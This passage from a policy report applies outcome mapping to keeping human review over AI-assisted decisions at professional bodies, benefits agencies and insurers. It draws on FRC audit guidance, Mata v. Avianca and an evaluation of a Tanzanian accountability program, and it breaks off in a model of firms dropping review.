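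Marker 4 follows from Beck and colleagues' finding that people flag fewer errors when flagging takes more work. Many employers would want a written reason for every refusal, because reasons help them find faults in the system. To avoid discouraging refusals, they could also ask for reasons for a sample of acceptances, or have someone else write up the refusals. False alarms also fell in the experiment when flagging took more work, so a deployer that removes the extra work should check whether its reviewers start refusing good proposals.

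Executives could avoid meeting marker 7 by disputing what counts as harm. The institute and the deployer should therefore agree on a threshold in advance, such as a certain number of refusals overturned on appeal or a detection rate below 50% in two tests in a row. Taking a decision back from the system also requires people who can still make it. An insurer that has dismissed its claims assessors may be unable to settle any claims after it switches the system off.

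### What professional bodies, regulators and courts do now

Professional bodies write rules for their members, often alongside a regulator. For auditors in the UK, that regulator is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* in March 2026. The FRC called it the first such guidance from any audit regulator in the world in its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

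The FRC wrote the guidance for the central technical teams at audit firms. It describes a human in the loop as someone who directs, authorizes or reviews what an AI system does while it runs. With an agentic system, that person may review the work only at certain control points. The FRC warns that decisions at these points can go wrong if the auditor doesn't understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or shows automation bias. Reviewers need enough competence to identify deficiencies, according to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). But the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) leaves the extent of human review and the other safeguards to professional judgment.

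ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, a page from a professional body for accountants, reminds readers that "the human auditor is always accountable". This makes clear who is responsible for a bad audit, but it doesn't give auditors more time to review the file. Because such guidance already exists, a progress marker for issuing guidance on responsibility would record little change among UK auditors.

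The FRC mentions that human knowledge and expertise might erode. It classes this as an organizational risk and sets it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits. That is a reasonable limit for audit guidance, but the same loss of skills would make competitive delegation hard to reverse.

The web version of the guidance is a good example of how to handle unreviewed work. It has a notice at the top that an AI tool converted the text from the original PDF, that no human verified the conversion and that readers should use the PDF as the official version. Not everything needs review, so a professional body could let members leave low-stakes work unchecked as long as they label it.

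Inspectors have been slower than guidance writers. DataSnipper, which sells software to auditors, reports that inspections haven't caught up with AI use, partly because of a one-year lag. The FRC planned to review the use of generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026. In November it also published guidance on how audit firms can stay independent when they use AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

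Lawyers can face a quicker check, because their opponents read what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and stood by the citations when the court questioned them. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that the amount of checking lawyers must do depends on the tool and the task, and that managers at law firms should set clear policies on using AI.

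A fabricated citation is easy to prove because anyone can look it up. A lawyer who signs an AI-written brief without reading it will probably escape notice if the citations are real. A doctor's assessment of a disability claim may get no outside scrutiny unless the claimant appeals. Sanctions for fabricated citations lead professionals to check for the errors that other people will notice, which may not be the errors that do the most harm.

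### Markers for professional bodies

For the three professional bodies, the institute could write:

> The institute intends to see professional bodies that require members to review AI-assisted work before signing it, and that explain what adequate review involves. These bodies inspect signed work, discipline members who sign without reviewing, and protect those who refuse to sign. They press employers to set caseloads that leave time for review, and they hold senior members responsible for the caseloads they set.

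These seven markers are also invented.

| Grade | Marker | What an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Expect to see | 1. The body issues guidance on who is responsible for AI-assisted work, with examples of adequate and inadequate review. | The guidance and its examples |
| Expect to see | 2. The body asks members every year how much AI-assisted work they sign and how long they have to check it. | The questions and the published results |
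| Like to see | 3. Inspectors examine a sample of signed work for evidence of review, including work with no known errors. | Inspection plans and findings |
| Like to see | 4. The body gives members a confidential way to report workloads that make review impossible, and raises the reports with employers. | The number of reports, and letters to employers |
| Like to see | 5. The body requires members to label AI-written work that nobody has reviewed. | The rule, and a sample of members' work |
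| Love to see | 6. Disciplinary panels penalize members for signing unreviewed work even when it turns out to be correct. | Published decisions |
| Love to see | 7. The body publishes a maximum caseload, presses employers to adopt it and disciplines senior members who order others to exceed it. | The limit, employers' replies and published decisions |

Marker 1 requires examples because "members remain responsible" is too vague to guide anyone. A useful example for doctors might describe a claim in which the AI's summary left out a specialist's letter and explain why a doctor who read only the summary had not reviewed the claim.

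Marker 6 goes well beyond what happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, because a panel would act without waiting for a fabricated case or an injured client. The panel would need evidence, and a signature doesn't show whether anyone read the document. Inspectors could look at how long the file was open, what the member changed and whether she can explain the reasoning. None of these is conclusive, so panels would probably begin with extreme cases, such as a doctor who signed 90 assessments in an hour.

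Marker 6 could do harm without marker 7. Under a strict rule, a reviewer with 200 cases a day would commit an offense every day. She could refuse to sign and perhaps lose her job, or carry on and hide how little she reads. Many of the managers who set caseloads belong to the same professions, so a professional body can discipline them too. Marker 4 would supply some of the evidence for that. The institute shouldn't count marker 6 as progress if the only people punished are junior members whose employers set impossible workloads.

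Unlike an agreement with a single deployer, a professional rule can affect every deployer in a market. If every insurer needs a doctor's signature to refuse a disability claim, a minimum review time for doctors applies to all of them. An insurer that follows the rule has less reason to fear that a rival will save money by ignoring it. This is one of the few ways a small institute could affect competitive delegation across a market without persuading each firm separately.

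Insurers can escape such a rule by redesigning the work so it no longer needs a signature. They might also move it to a country where another body makes the rules. The institute should therefore track how many decisions still need a professional's signature, as well as how carefully professionals review them.

Employers will also object that professional bodies want more work for their members. The objection has some merit, since a rule that quadruples the time per case quadruples the demand for reviewers. Planted errors can help settle the argument. If reviewers with ten minutes catch no more of them than reviewers with five, the body should lower its minimum.

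### A precedent at the UK Department for Transport

Writing progress markers requires getting busy people to agree on what they should be doing. The UK Department for Transport's *A behavioural science and systems thinking approach* (2025) describes a similar exercise, in which the department tried to identify what its staff would be doing if it had adopted AI successfully. It counted a behavior only if someone could observe it directly or indirectly, much as outcome mapping does.

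Two of the department's social researchers drafted a map of who should do what. They then invited people from nine groups, including procurement staff, data scientists and ordinary users, to one of six online workshops. Participants wrote down what they expected their own group to do once the department was using AI effectively and safely. They also noted which behaviors would be difficult, why, and what might help. The researchers grouped similar answers, filled in details from government guidance and had representatives of each group check the result. They added a legal group later and used guidance from senior AI experts to identify its behaviors. The final map contains 48 behaviors and ten groups.

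Some of these could be added unchanged to the institute's sets. Users should report problems, disclose when they have used AI to produce something, and go back to "non-AI methods if AI proves unsuitable". The last is a milder version of taking back a delegated decision. The department assigned it to users, but at an insurer an executive would probably have to decide.

The researchers acknowledge that the map is probably incomplete and that they had time to explore only some of the reasons a behavior might be hard. They describe what staff should do, but not whether staff later did it. So the exercise is good evidence that people in a large organization can name observable behaviors for themselves, but it doesn't show that naming them changes anything.

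The department's purpose also differed from the institute's. The department wanted staff to adopt AI, and one of the 48 behaviors is encouraging teams to use it, which includes addressing both skepticism and uncritical enthusiasm. The institute should be careful about addressing skepticism, because the skeptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught more errors.

Users in the department are supposed to set up human oversight and check that the AI's output is true. But none of the 48 behaviors involves setting how much time they get for this or how many items they have to check. That may be because the researchers asked each group about its own conduct, and users usually can't reduce their own workload.

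The institute could run similar workshops at its 12 deployers, with two changes. It should meet reviewers and managers separately at first, because a reviewer may not want to tell her manager that she can't keep up. It should also ask each participant what someone else would have to do to make the behavior they described possible. A reviewer who had written "read the whole file before agreeing to a refusal" might then add that her manager would have to halve her caseload.

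## Choosing strategies and recording what changes

Progress markers describe what partners might do. To plan its own work, a program draws up a strategy map for each type of partner, a table with two rows and a column for each of three kinds of strategy. With a causal strategy, staff produce something themselves, such as a report, a grant or a rule. With a persuasive strategy, they try to change what people know or think, often through a single event or publication. With a supportive strategy, they help people over a longer period, for instance by mentoring them or building a network. The top row lists strategies aimed at the partner, and the bottom row those aimed at its surroundings, such as the rules it works under and the information it receives.

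Earl and colleagues suggest that each person in the workshop write down seven to ten strategies. Pairs then choose their best five and present them to the group. The facilitator sorts the ideas into the table's six cells but doesn't show anyone the table until the discussion is over, because people understand it more easily once it contains their own examples.

For the 25 buying agencies, the invented institute's map could look like this:

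| | Causal | Persuasive | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the agency | Staff write an override clause and a list of questions for bidders, and give both to the agency. | Staff run a one-day workshop where procurement officers practice questioning vendors. | One staff member advises the agency throughout a purchase, from the first draft of the tender to the first reading of the override log. |
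| Aimed at its surroundings | Staff get the finance ministry to require override rights in every contract for AI that helps decide claims. | Staff publish a comparison of vendors' standard terms and brief auditors and the trade press on it. | Staff set up a network in which agencies share clauses and negotiate with vendors together. |

### What the institute can afford

The clause, the workshop and the comparison of vendors take little staff time, because staff can prepare each one once and use it with many agencies. Advising an agency throughout a purchase takes much more. The institute's staff have about 3,600 working days in total over the program. If a purchase takes two years and the adviser spends two days a month on it, advising all 25 agencies would take 1,200 days, a third of the total. Advising six would take 288 days, which is manageable if staff choose agencies that are about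 to buy something.

The institute can't bring about the ministry rule, however much it spends, because it has no regular access to the ministry. Earl and colleagues' example of a strategy map comes from a program on HIV/AIDS research. That program made work with women and youth a condition of its grants, a rule it could set because it was providing the money. The institute should leave this cell empty for now, which the method allows.

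The network needs more support than it seems to. Earl and colleagues point out that one strategy often requires several others. A network of tobacco-control advocates, for instance, might need training, an email list and somewhere to meet. The institute should still make the network one of its main strategies, because agencies can't jointly turn away vendors who reject their override clause (marker 9) unless they are already in touch.

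### Why control falls

According to Earl and colleagues, a program has primary control over the consequences only when it uses causal strategies. The institute can guarantee that every agency receives a good clause, but an officer may still not use it.

A workshop leads to a better contract only if the officer learns something, agrees with it, remembers it when the next tender comes up and gets it past her agency's lawyers. An adviser who works with her for two years probably has more influence than a workshop, but the officer and her colleagues still make the decisions. In the network, the agencies might agree on a weaker clause than the one the institute wrote. The institute should usually accept that, because once the funding ends, agencies are more likely to keep using a clause they wrote themselves.

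Each kind of strategy also needs different evidence. Staff can count the clauses they delivered, but to judge a workshop they need to ask participants what they now do differently. For an adviser or a network, Earl and colleagues recommend collecting stories, since no single event shows whether the relationship is working.

### Three journals

Staff keep separate journals for their partners' behavior (the outcome journal), their own strategies (the strategy journal) and how well the program functions as an organization (the performance journal). An entry in the strategy journal records the resources staff used, what they produced, how well the strategy worked and what follow-up it needs.

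The performance journal covers eight organizational practices that the program uses to check its own work. Staff should look for new ideas and resources, ask outsiders for candid feedback, keep the support of whoever oversees them, improve their services, return to partners they have already helped, share what they learn, experiment, and set aside time to reflect. Earl and colleagues advise tracking only two or three key actions. The institute might count the changes it made because of outside feedback and the agencies it revisited six months after they signed a contract. Return visits matter most here because they are how staff would discover that an agency had stopped using its override log.

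An entry in the outcome journal describes a change, who and what contributed to it, the evidence, anything unexpected, and what the program should now do differently. In Earl and colleagues' example, the partners in a Chilean model forest (a forest management partnership) signed a formal agreement. The entry partly credits the program officer, who advised on the wording. It also mentions World Wildlife Fund conferences, because the partners wanted the agreement in place before they attended one. The entry contains an error, since it covers January to March 2000 but dates the signing to June 30 of that year, so it's worth having a second person read each entry.

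*Example outcome journal template* (Hearn, 2021) provides a shorter form. Staff fill it in soon after they observe something, linking the observation to particular markers instead of going through the whole list. They also record how significant the change is. The invented entry below combines the two formats. For a single agency, Earl and colleagues suggest rating a marker high if the agency acted in favor of the change, medium if it was passive, and low if it ignored the goal or acted against it.

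| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agency and period | Agency 7, a regional benefits agency, months 13 to 15 |
| Contributors | Two institute staff. The agency's procurement officer read the draft and corrected one date. |
| Markers | Marker 6 (renegotiates a contract that lacks override logs or exit rights): high. Marker 5 (limits cases per reviewer): low, after a high rating in month 12. Marker 7 (reads the override log every quarter): too early to rate. |
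| Description of change | In month 14, the agency refused to renew its claims system on the vendor's standard terms. Six weeks later, the vendor agreed to keep an override log and to return the agency's data if the contract ended. |
| Contributing factors and actors | The agency's lawyers had planned to ask for exit rights before they met the institute. A rival vendor already offered override logs. The national audit office had criticized another agency's contract in month 12. The procurement officer attended the institute's workshop in month 9 and adapted its clause on logs. |
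| Sources of evidence | Two letters to the vendor, three drafts and the signed contract. The vendor's account manager confirmed by phone that the agency had asked for the log. |
| Unanticipated change | The new terms cost 4% more. To pay for them, the head of service raised the limit from 50 to 65 cases per reviewer per day. |
| Significance | The agency can now find out how often reviewers overrule the system. But reviewers have less time for each case, so they may do it less often. |
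| Lessons and response | Staff will meet the head of service in month 16 to discuss the limit, and will ask to see the first quarter's log in month 18. In future negotiations, they will ask early on who will pay for the new terms. |

An institute that recorded only progress would have reported a success here. *20 years of Outcome Mapping* recommends also recording what has not changed or has gone backwards. The list of contributing factors is equally important, though it only records what staff thought at the time and does not prove that the institute contributed.

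### Scoring 25 agencies

Staff can see how the whole group is doing by counting how many agencies meet each marker. Suppose the institute rates a marker high (3 points) if 20 or more agencies meet it, medium (2 points) if 10 to 19 do, and low (1 point) if 1 to 9 do. A marker that no agency meets gets 0. Earl and colleagues suggest slightly different ranges for a group of 25, in which "low" covers everything from 0 to 49%, so a marker that 12 agencies met would get the same rating as one that none met.

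The invented readings below use the twelve markers for buying agencies.

| Grade | Marker | Agencies at month 12 | Points | Agencies at month 24 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect | 1. Marks up a current contract | 12 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| Expect | 2. States in the tender who decides what | 4 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Expect | 3. Questions every bidder about reversal | 5 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Like | 4. Has caseworkers try shortlisted systems | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
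| Like | 5. Limits cases per reviewer | 3 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Like | 6. Refuses or renegotiates a weak contract | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Like | 7. Reads the override log and acts on it | 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Like | 8. Keeps new AI features off until someone assigns review | 4 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| Love | 9. Joins other agencies in turning vendors away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love | 10. Publishes the contracts it refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
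| Love | 11. Pays more for a system that staff can overrule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love | 12. Suspends a system when review stops working | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | **Average** | | **0.75** | | **1.33** |

After a year, no agency had met any of the "love to see" markers, although the average had risen from 0.75 to 1.33, which would look good in a report to a funder. The agencies were writing better tenders and reading their logs, but none had paid more for a system its staff could overrule, or stopped using a system when review failed. Those acts would show whether the agencies could resist competitive delegation.

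A very different group could also average 1.33, such as one with the same "expect to see" scores at month 24 but with a few agencies meeting each of the other nine markers. The institute should therefore report the three grades separately. Between months 12 and 24, "expect to see" rose from 1.33 to 2.33, "like to see" rose from 1.0 to 1.8, and "love to see" stayed at zero.

Earl and colleagues offer a more elaborate score out of 100 for a set of 15 markers. It gives more points for deeper markers, plus a bonus when a partner completes a grade. Even so, a program could reach 73 points without any partner meeting a "love to see" marker. They warn that a single score means little and say staff should look at how it changes over time. Tracking the change wouldn't help here, because the average rose.

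The counts can also be misleading. Suppose that only 16 agencies had invited bids for an AI system by month 24, and 14 of them had met marker 2. The marker would still score only medium, even though nearly every agency that could have met it had done so. Staff should therefore record how many agencies had an opportunity to meet each marker. They should also keep a list of names, because a rise from 3 agencies to 11 on marker 5 would not show that Agency 7 had dropped out.

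### When to revise the markers

If a marker hasn't moved for a long time, Earl and colleagues advise staff to ask whether the problem is the marker or the strategy. Circumstances may have changed so much that the marker no longer describes a useful change, or the program may need to try a different strategy.

The zeros in the table call for different responses. No agency met marker 11, but perhaps none had yet faced a choice between a cheap system and a better one. If so, the marker should stay as it is. Marker 9 depends on agencies acting together, so if the institute had spent two years on workshops and hardly started its network, it should change its strategy.

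Staff will be tempted to replace a hard marker with an easier one shortly before a report is due. To guard against this, they should write down the reason for each revision, keep the old marker's readings and tell the funder about the change.

### What the method costs

Earl and colleagues give a duration for each step of the workshop. The vision and the mission take two hours each, and choosing boundary partners takes one. The outcome challenges and progress markers for four types of partner take another five hours. Each type also needs an hour for its strategy map and 30 minutes for organizational practices, which brings the design to 16 hours. The institute could save an hour and a half by discussing its organizational practices once, since they are about the institute and not its partners.

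Planning the monitoring takes about eight more hours. That brings the total to 24 hours, or three full working days without breaks, and leaves no time to plan an evaluation. *20 years of Outcome Mapping* reports that practitioners have also added a preliminary step since 2001, in which staff map the wider system of actors.

Five people can easily manage this. Together they would spend 15 of their 3,600 working days on the workshop. The manual's process is meant for 18 to 25 participants, so the institute could also invite some procurement officers and reviewers, who would know things its staff don't.

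Monitoring is the main burden. Earl and colleagues suggest meeting every two to three months, or 12 to 18 times over the program. But by their estimates, even 18 meetings would take only about 1% of the institute's time.

But those estimates assume that staff already know what their partners have done. The marker sets for the institute's four types of partner require 437 judgments in every round, 300 of them about buying agencies. If each judgment took an hour of reading contracts and calling people, one round would take about 55 working days. Twelve rounds would take about 655 days, which is nearly all the working time of one of the five staff.

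Van Ongevalle (2014), in *simplifying heavy intentional designs*, describes a teacher education program that had the same problem. Its partners included seven departments at each of eleven colleges, or 77 groups, with long lists of markers. The program grouped its markers into broader categories so that staff had fewer to monitor. The institute could do the same, but it would risk losing the distinction between having an override log and reading it. It would do better to check every marker less often, or to follow a sample of agencies closely. Earl and colleagues also allow a program to monitor only one or two types of partner, such as those that are new or risky.

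### Self-assessment and outside evidence

Earl and colleagues defend the method's reliance on self-assessment by arguing that the people who carry out a program are the easiest and most reliable source of data. They acknowledge that staff can hide failures, but say that in IDRC's experience staff are often harder on themselves than an outside evaluator. They also argue that a program can't hire someone else to do its learning.

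That may be true of how staff judge their own work, but they may be less strict with a procurement officer they like and will need to work with again next year. The officer also has good reason to describe her agency favorably. Earl and colleagues give no figures for their claim, and staff at IDRC may have had less to fear from an honest report than staff at a small institute that needs another grant.

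The institute could compare what it hears with three kinds of public record.

- **Contract registers** list what many governments buy and from whom. Where a register includes the contract itself, staff can check for an override clause without asking the agency. But registers often leave out detailed terms, and a clause doesn't show whether anyone uses it.
- **Court records** can show how a decision was really made, because a refused claimant's lawyer may ask who looked at the file and for how long. They cover only the cases that people fight over, and may appear years after the decision.
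- **Company filings**, such as an insurer's annual report, may mention new AI systems or cuts in staff. Companies write them for investors and have little reason to disclose how many cases each reviewer handles.

None of these sources would have revealed that Agency 7 had raised its caseload limit. Somebody at the agency had to tell the institute, and she would be less likely to do so if she thought the institute was trying to catch her out. So self-assessment is the better source for early changes and setbacks. For "love to see" markers and anything it plans to publish, the institute should require a document or an account from someone with no reason to flatter the agency. It should record the kind of evidence in each journal entry.

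### How often to review

Earl and colleagues chose to have staff meet every two to three months as a compromise. Staff who meet less often remember only the highlights, while those who meet more often may get discouraged by how slowly things change. The Outcome Mapping Learning Community's *systematic monitoring of progress markers* describes a cycle of four or six months, with a more thorough review each year.

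For AI, even two months can be too long. Suppose an agency's caseworkers try a system in month 10 and find that they can see enough to disagree with it. In month 11, the vendor replaces the model, and the explanations on the screen become shorter. At the month 12 review, staff would record that the agency had met marker 4, although nobody had tested the system it was now using. Developers' policies can also change between reviews, as Anthropic's did.

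The agencies change much more slowly, so scoring all 25 every two months would be expensive and would mostly produce the same numbers. A faster cycle for everything could also still miss a change in a model.

The institute should instead separate recording from scoring. As Hearn's form encourages, staff would write an entry within a few days of events such as a vendor replacing a model, a developer revising a policy, an agency changing its caseloads or a court ruling against a partner. Each entry about a system would name the version, and a new version would reopen any marker that depended on a test of the old one. Staff would still meet every two to three months to discuss the entries and adjust their strategies, but would score the full set of markers only every six months. Six rounds would take about 330 working days, half as many as a quarterly cycle.

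## Judging whether a program contributed: evidence from Tanzania

Someone still has to check whether the explanations in an outcome journal are right. Anyone planning to use outcome mapping on government agencies and AI companies will also want to know whether it has worked on powerful institutions before. The Accountability in Tanzania program (AcT) is a useful case because it used outcome mapping to influence a government, and outsiders evaluated the program.

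### From a British fund to Tanzanian officials

Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) funded AcT, which ran from 2009 to 2016 with a budget of £31 million. The accounting firm KPMG managed it. According to the Outcome Mapping Learning Community's page on the program, AcT made 31 grants to 28 civil society groups. DFID hoped that stronger groups would make the government more responsive to citizens.

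The program's boundary partners were the groups it funded. Its staff wanted them to study local politics before choosing a strategy, to review whether their work was having any effect, and to manage their money well. Each group chose its own boundary partners, often including officials. For the program's staff, those officials were partners of partners, like the AI executives whom the invented institute hopes to reach through public buyers.

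*Strengthening Civil Society in Tanzania* (Hearn and Mapunda, 2012) describes how this worked in a forest project. The two groups running the project chose six types of partner: village governments, members of a network of community forest groups, district officials, the national forestry division, major wood buyers and other civil society groups. The two groups would "love to see" the other civil society groups lobby successfully for protection of Tanzania's most biodiverse forests. Money and advice were meant to reach the two groups first, then the people they worked with, and finally the officials who could enforce forest law.

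Programs didn't always influence people in the way they expected. The forest groups found that media campaigns influenced the forestry division more than villagers' reports of illegal activity did, and officials told the groups that they felt under pressure, so the groups planned more media work. Oxfam, another grantee, assumed in its Chukua Hatua project that leaders would respond once citizens demanded more of them. Its journals showed that community leaders weren't responding as expected, so Oxfam started a pilot to support them directly.

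These two course changes are the best evidence that the method was useful, because staff found a mistaken assumption while they could still act on it. But Hearn and Mapunda interviewed only ten people from four groups, and Mapunda worked for Oxfam.

### What the evaluators found

Itad, an evaluation consultancy, wrote the *Independent Evaluation of the Accountability in Tanzania Programme (AcT)* (2015) for DFID Tanzania. The evaluators read program documents and studies that AcT had commissioned, and spent two weeks in Tanzania in November 2014. They met 17 of the 25 active partners, chosen in agreement with AcT and partly because they were easy to reach. They warn that the work fell "somewhere between a review and more formal evaluation" and relied heavily on their own judgment.

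Most of the people the evaluators met had received AcT's money or worked with someone who had. They also spoke to a former partner and an unsuccessful applicant, but they had no comparison group. On their field visit they interviewed only three district officers, although the program existed to change how officials behaved.

AcT had beaten most of its targets for outputs, such as the number of people it reached through the media, but had only partly met its targets for outcomes, which counted decisions by officials and elected representatives. AcT classed these decisions as immediate, intermediate or final. It had 28 final outcomes at district and regional level and 15 at national level.

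The evaluators thought that stronger local results were inevitable, since most of the groups worked locally and national change is harder and slower. In the UK government's *Independent Evaluation of the Accountability in Tanzania Programme Management Response* (2015), the program's managers replied that the evaluators had underestimated the links between local and national work. Local results also varied. Final outcomes made up 65% of the reported results among local civil servants but only 25% among local councillors, which was lower than the 35% among members of parliament.

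The gap between outputs and outcomes matters more than the gap between local and national results. AcT assumed that reaching people would help to change what officials did. The evaluators saw no strong correlation between the number of people reached and changes in officials' behavior, but they allowed that the effect might take time. The managers agreed that they needed to test the program's assumptions. An institute that had trained hundreds of procurement officers would have the same problem if the officers' agencies kept signing the same contracts.

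The evaluators credited AcT's success more to the people who ran it, their understanding of local conditions and their relationships with partners than to its systems. They did think that one of those systems, outcome mapping, had helped the groups pay attention to their surroundings. But another organization could copy the journals and markers and get much worse results. The evaluators also thought that such intensive support limited how many partners a program could manage. AcT had 25 active partners when they visited, and the invented institute has 42 with a staff of five.

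Tanzania's national government does not appear to have become more accountable in any lasting way. African observer missions and UN bodies found that the October 2025 election fell short of international standards and involved violence and serious human rights violations (Polvi, McConnell and colleagues, 2025, *Sustainable Growth and Investment Partnerships Evaluation*). The election is weak evidence against AcT, which had closed nine years earlier and was one small influence among many, but it is a good reason not to treat a list of local decisions as proof of national change.

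### The trouble with counting outcomes

DFID's *Terms of Reference* for a successor program cite 198 "verified outcomes" that benefited society. The terms don't say who verified them or how.

The total also depends on what counts as one outcome. AcT's database held more than 2,000 results, some of which contained several smaller ones. The evaluators' table for 2013–14 alone includes more than 300 final results, but elsewhere they give 43 final outcomes. Comparing cost per result can also mislead, because some results are more advanced than others. In the same table, land projects produced 92 results for about £640,000 and education projects 37 for £2.3 million, but nearly all the land results were immediate ones, the least advanced type.

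Individual results can be more persuasive than the total. A study that the evaluators cite found that AcT's partners had helped identify £560,000 in misused funds, of which £324,000 was recovered, and an auditor could check both figures. The invented institute should describe its most important cases in full. It should also decide early whether an agency that adds an override clause to five contracts has produced one outcome or five.

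### What the groups thought of the method

In October 2014, two consultants examined how useful the method had been to 20 of AcT's partners. *Assessing the Value of Outcome Mapping* (MacDonald and Miner, 2014) found that it had helped 19 of them choose boundary partners and 16 link their objectives to results. HelpAge International, for example, realized it had left out the police.

The groups also found the method harder work than they had expected. One had to make more field visits to keep up with the data, and told Hearn and Mapunda that it would choose fewer boundary partners if it could start again. Another worried about handling data from 21 partner organizations. Oxfam was working in 200 villages and couldn't visit them all, so it hired consultants to monitor a sample.

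AcT's managers had assumed that one training course would be enough, but learned that they had to keep helping the groups. On the Learning Community's page, they describe outcome mapping as "not for the faint-hearted". Some of the groups' staff also worried that progress markers weren't objective, because two people could disagree about whether a partner had met one. But community members with no training could use the markers, which they couldn't easily do with indicators based on percentages and technical definitions.

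*Outcome mapping*, a learning brief from the think tank ODI (Buell, Malallah and Mason, 2020), reports that all but one of the grantees adopted the method. AcT strongly encouraged it but did not require it, though grantees may have found it hard to refuse their funder.

### Does outcome mapping achieve more than other methods?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison that could answer this. The studies of AcT don't compare groups that used outcome mapping with similar groups that didn't. Buell and colleagues studied two programs that had both benefited from the method, and they acknowledge that this reveals little about where it may not work.

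The comparison would have been difficult to make at AcT, because almost all its grantees used the method. They also received money and help with their finances at the same time, which might have explained any improvement. But AcT introduced the method gradually, to 8 groups by March 2011 and 16 by April 2012. If its managers had chosen the first groups by lot, and someone had counted officials' decisions by the same rule for every group, comparing the earlier and later groups would have been informative.

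Belcher, Davel and Claus (2020), in *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research*, argue that experiments are inappropriate for research projects of this kind because each case is unique and it is very hard to find another that shows what would have happened without the project. That is true of the institute's work with two AI developers, but less true of its work with 25 agencies that buy similar systems from similar vendors. If 12 agencies were about to make a purchase and the institute could advise only six, it could choose the six at random and compare them with the other six. With so few agencies, it would detect only a large difference. The comparison would also test the adviser rather than outcome mapping, but the institute probably cares more about whether its adviser is worth the cost.

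### Working backward from a change

Most claims a program wants to make will concern single events that it can't repeat. In Tanzania, the forest groups had been publicizing illegal mining in the Eastern Usambara forest when the vice president unexpectedly visited the area and met the district commissioner. Hearn and Mapunda say it is very hard to tell how much the media campaign had influenced the vice president.

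Outcome harvesting is a method for such cases. BetterEvaluation relates it to outcome mapping and describes it as starting with changes that have already happened and working backward to the program's plausible contribution. The evaluator writes a short statement of what changed, why it matters and what the program did to help. People who know the case but don't work for the program then check the statement.

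Polvi and colleagues used this method to study British efforts to promote growth and investment in Tanzania. They began with open-ended discussions to find out what had changed, and chose five outcomes together with the British High Commission, which had commissioned the study. They then gathered more evidence on each, consulting over 60 people in all. On tax reform, they concluded that Britain had helped build momentum and contributed to the creation of a presidential commission. Tax revenue had also grown relative to the economy, but they said this was not due to Britain alone.

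Starting from changes makes it easy to overlook failures. If the institute collected outcomes only from agencies that refused bad contracts, it would learn nothing about those that received the same advice and signed. Letting the client help choose the outcomes, as Polvi and colleagues did, may add to the problem. The institute should also ask what happened at agencies where nothing seems to have changed.

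A plausible statement about a program's contribution can still be wrong, and Belcher and colleagues point out that outcome mapping does not test alternative explanations. They recommend borrowing from contribution analysis, in which an evaluator sets out how the program is supposed to have caused a change and then tests competing explanations against the evidence. Polvi and colleagues added this step to their outcome harvest. For Chukua Hatua, Oxfam combined outcome harvesting with process tracing, in which evaluators look for evidence that fits one explanation and not another.

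### Testing a claim about a refused contract

Suppose the institute writes this statement about one of its agencies:

> In month 22, Agency 12 refused to buy an AI system for deciding disability claims because its caseworkers could not reverse the system's proposals. The refusal was significant because caseworkers still decide the agency's 30,000 claims a year, although the system would have been faster. The institute contributed through its list of questions, which the procurement officer sent to the vendor in month 19. The vendor's reply showed that caseworkers could comment on a proposal but could not reverse it.

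The agency might have refused for other reasons. Its ministry cut its budget in month 20, so perhaps it could no longer afford the system. The national audit office had also criticized another agency's contract in month 12, which might have been enough to put Agency 12 off. An outside evaluator could test all three explanations, with these invented results:

| Explanation | Evidence that would separate it from the others | What the evaluator found |
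|---|---|---|
| The institute's questions exposed the problem. | Whether anyone at the agency knew about it before the vendor replied | The vendor's reply is the first mention of it in the agency's files. |
| The agency could not afford the system. | Whether the agency still refused at a price it could pay | In month 21, the vendor cut its price to fit the reduced budget. The agency still refused. |
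| The audit office had already persuaded the agency. | Whether the agency cared about override rights before it saw the questions, and what similar agencies outside the program did | In month 13, the head of service told staff to buy only systems that caseworkers could overrule. Of five similar agencies outside the program, two refused such contracts and three signed without asking about override rights. |

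The discount makes the budget a poor explanation. The audit report clearly mattered, since the head of service had set the standard months before the agency used the institute's questions. It might even have been enough on its own, because two agencies refused similar contracts without the institute's help. But three others signed without asking, so Agency 12 could have made the same mistake.

The institute should therefore claim only that its questions probably helped the agency find out, before signing, that the system failed a test the agency had already set. It did not persuade the agency to care about override rights. If the institute had briefed the auditors before their report, it might have contributed that way too, but it would need separate evidence for that.

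The evaluator should ask the head of service, the vendor's account manager and an auditor to check each part of the statement separately, because someone may agree about what changed but disagree about why. Their interests may also affect their answers. The account manager may prefer to blame the budget, since a lost sale is less embarrassing if the customer ran out of money than if the product lacked a basic control. The head of service may want credit for her own instruction. If their accounts conflict, the evaluator should give most weight to letters and emails written before anyone knew how the purchase would end.

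## When partners cannot or will not change

Agency 12 could refuse its contract without losing anything to another agency, but an insurer that pays for careful review may lose customers to competitors that cut theirs. Outcome mapping makes little allowance for this difference. Earl and colleagues assume that "the boundary partners control change" and that a program only gives them temporary access to resources, ideas and opportunities. The groups in their test workshops were also "relatively free of conflict" because their members shared a cause. Some of the institute's partners will want to keep effective review but be unable to afford it when their rivals drop it, and others won't want to keep it at all.

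### A model with ten firms

Suppose ten insurers each decide every year whether to keep effective review. Keeping it costs a firm $4 million a year. Each firm that drops it costs each of the ten, itself included, $1 million, because wrongful refusals make the public distrust every insurer and because fewer people train as claims assessors.

A firm that drops review saves 4 and suffers 1 of the harm it causes, so it ends up 3 better off whatever the other nine do. All ten therefore drop review and lose 10 each, although they would have lost only 4 each if they had all kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

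| Firms that keep review | Result for each firm that keeps it | Result for each firm that drops it | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −10 | −100 |
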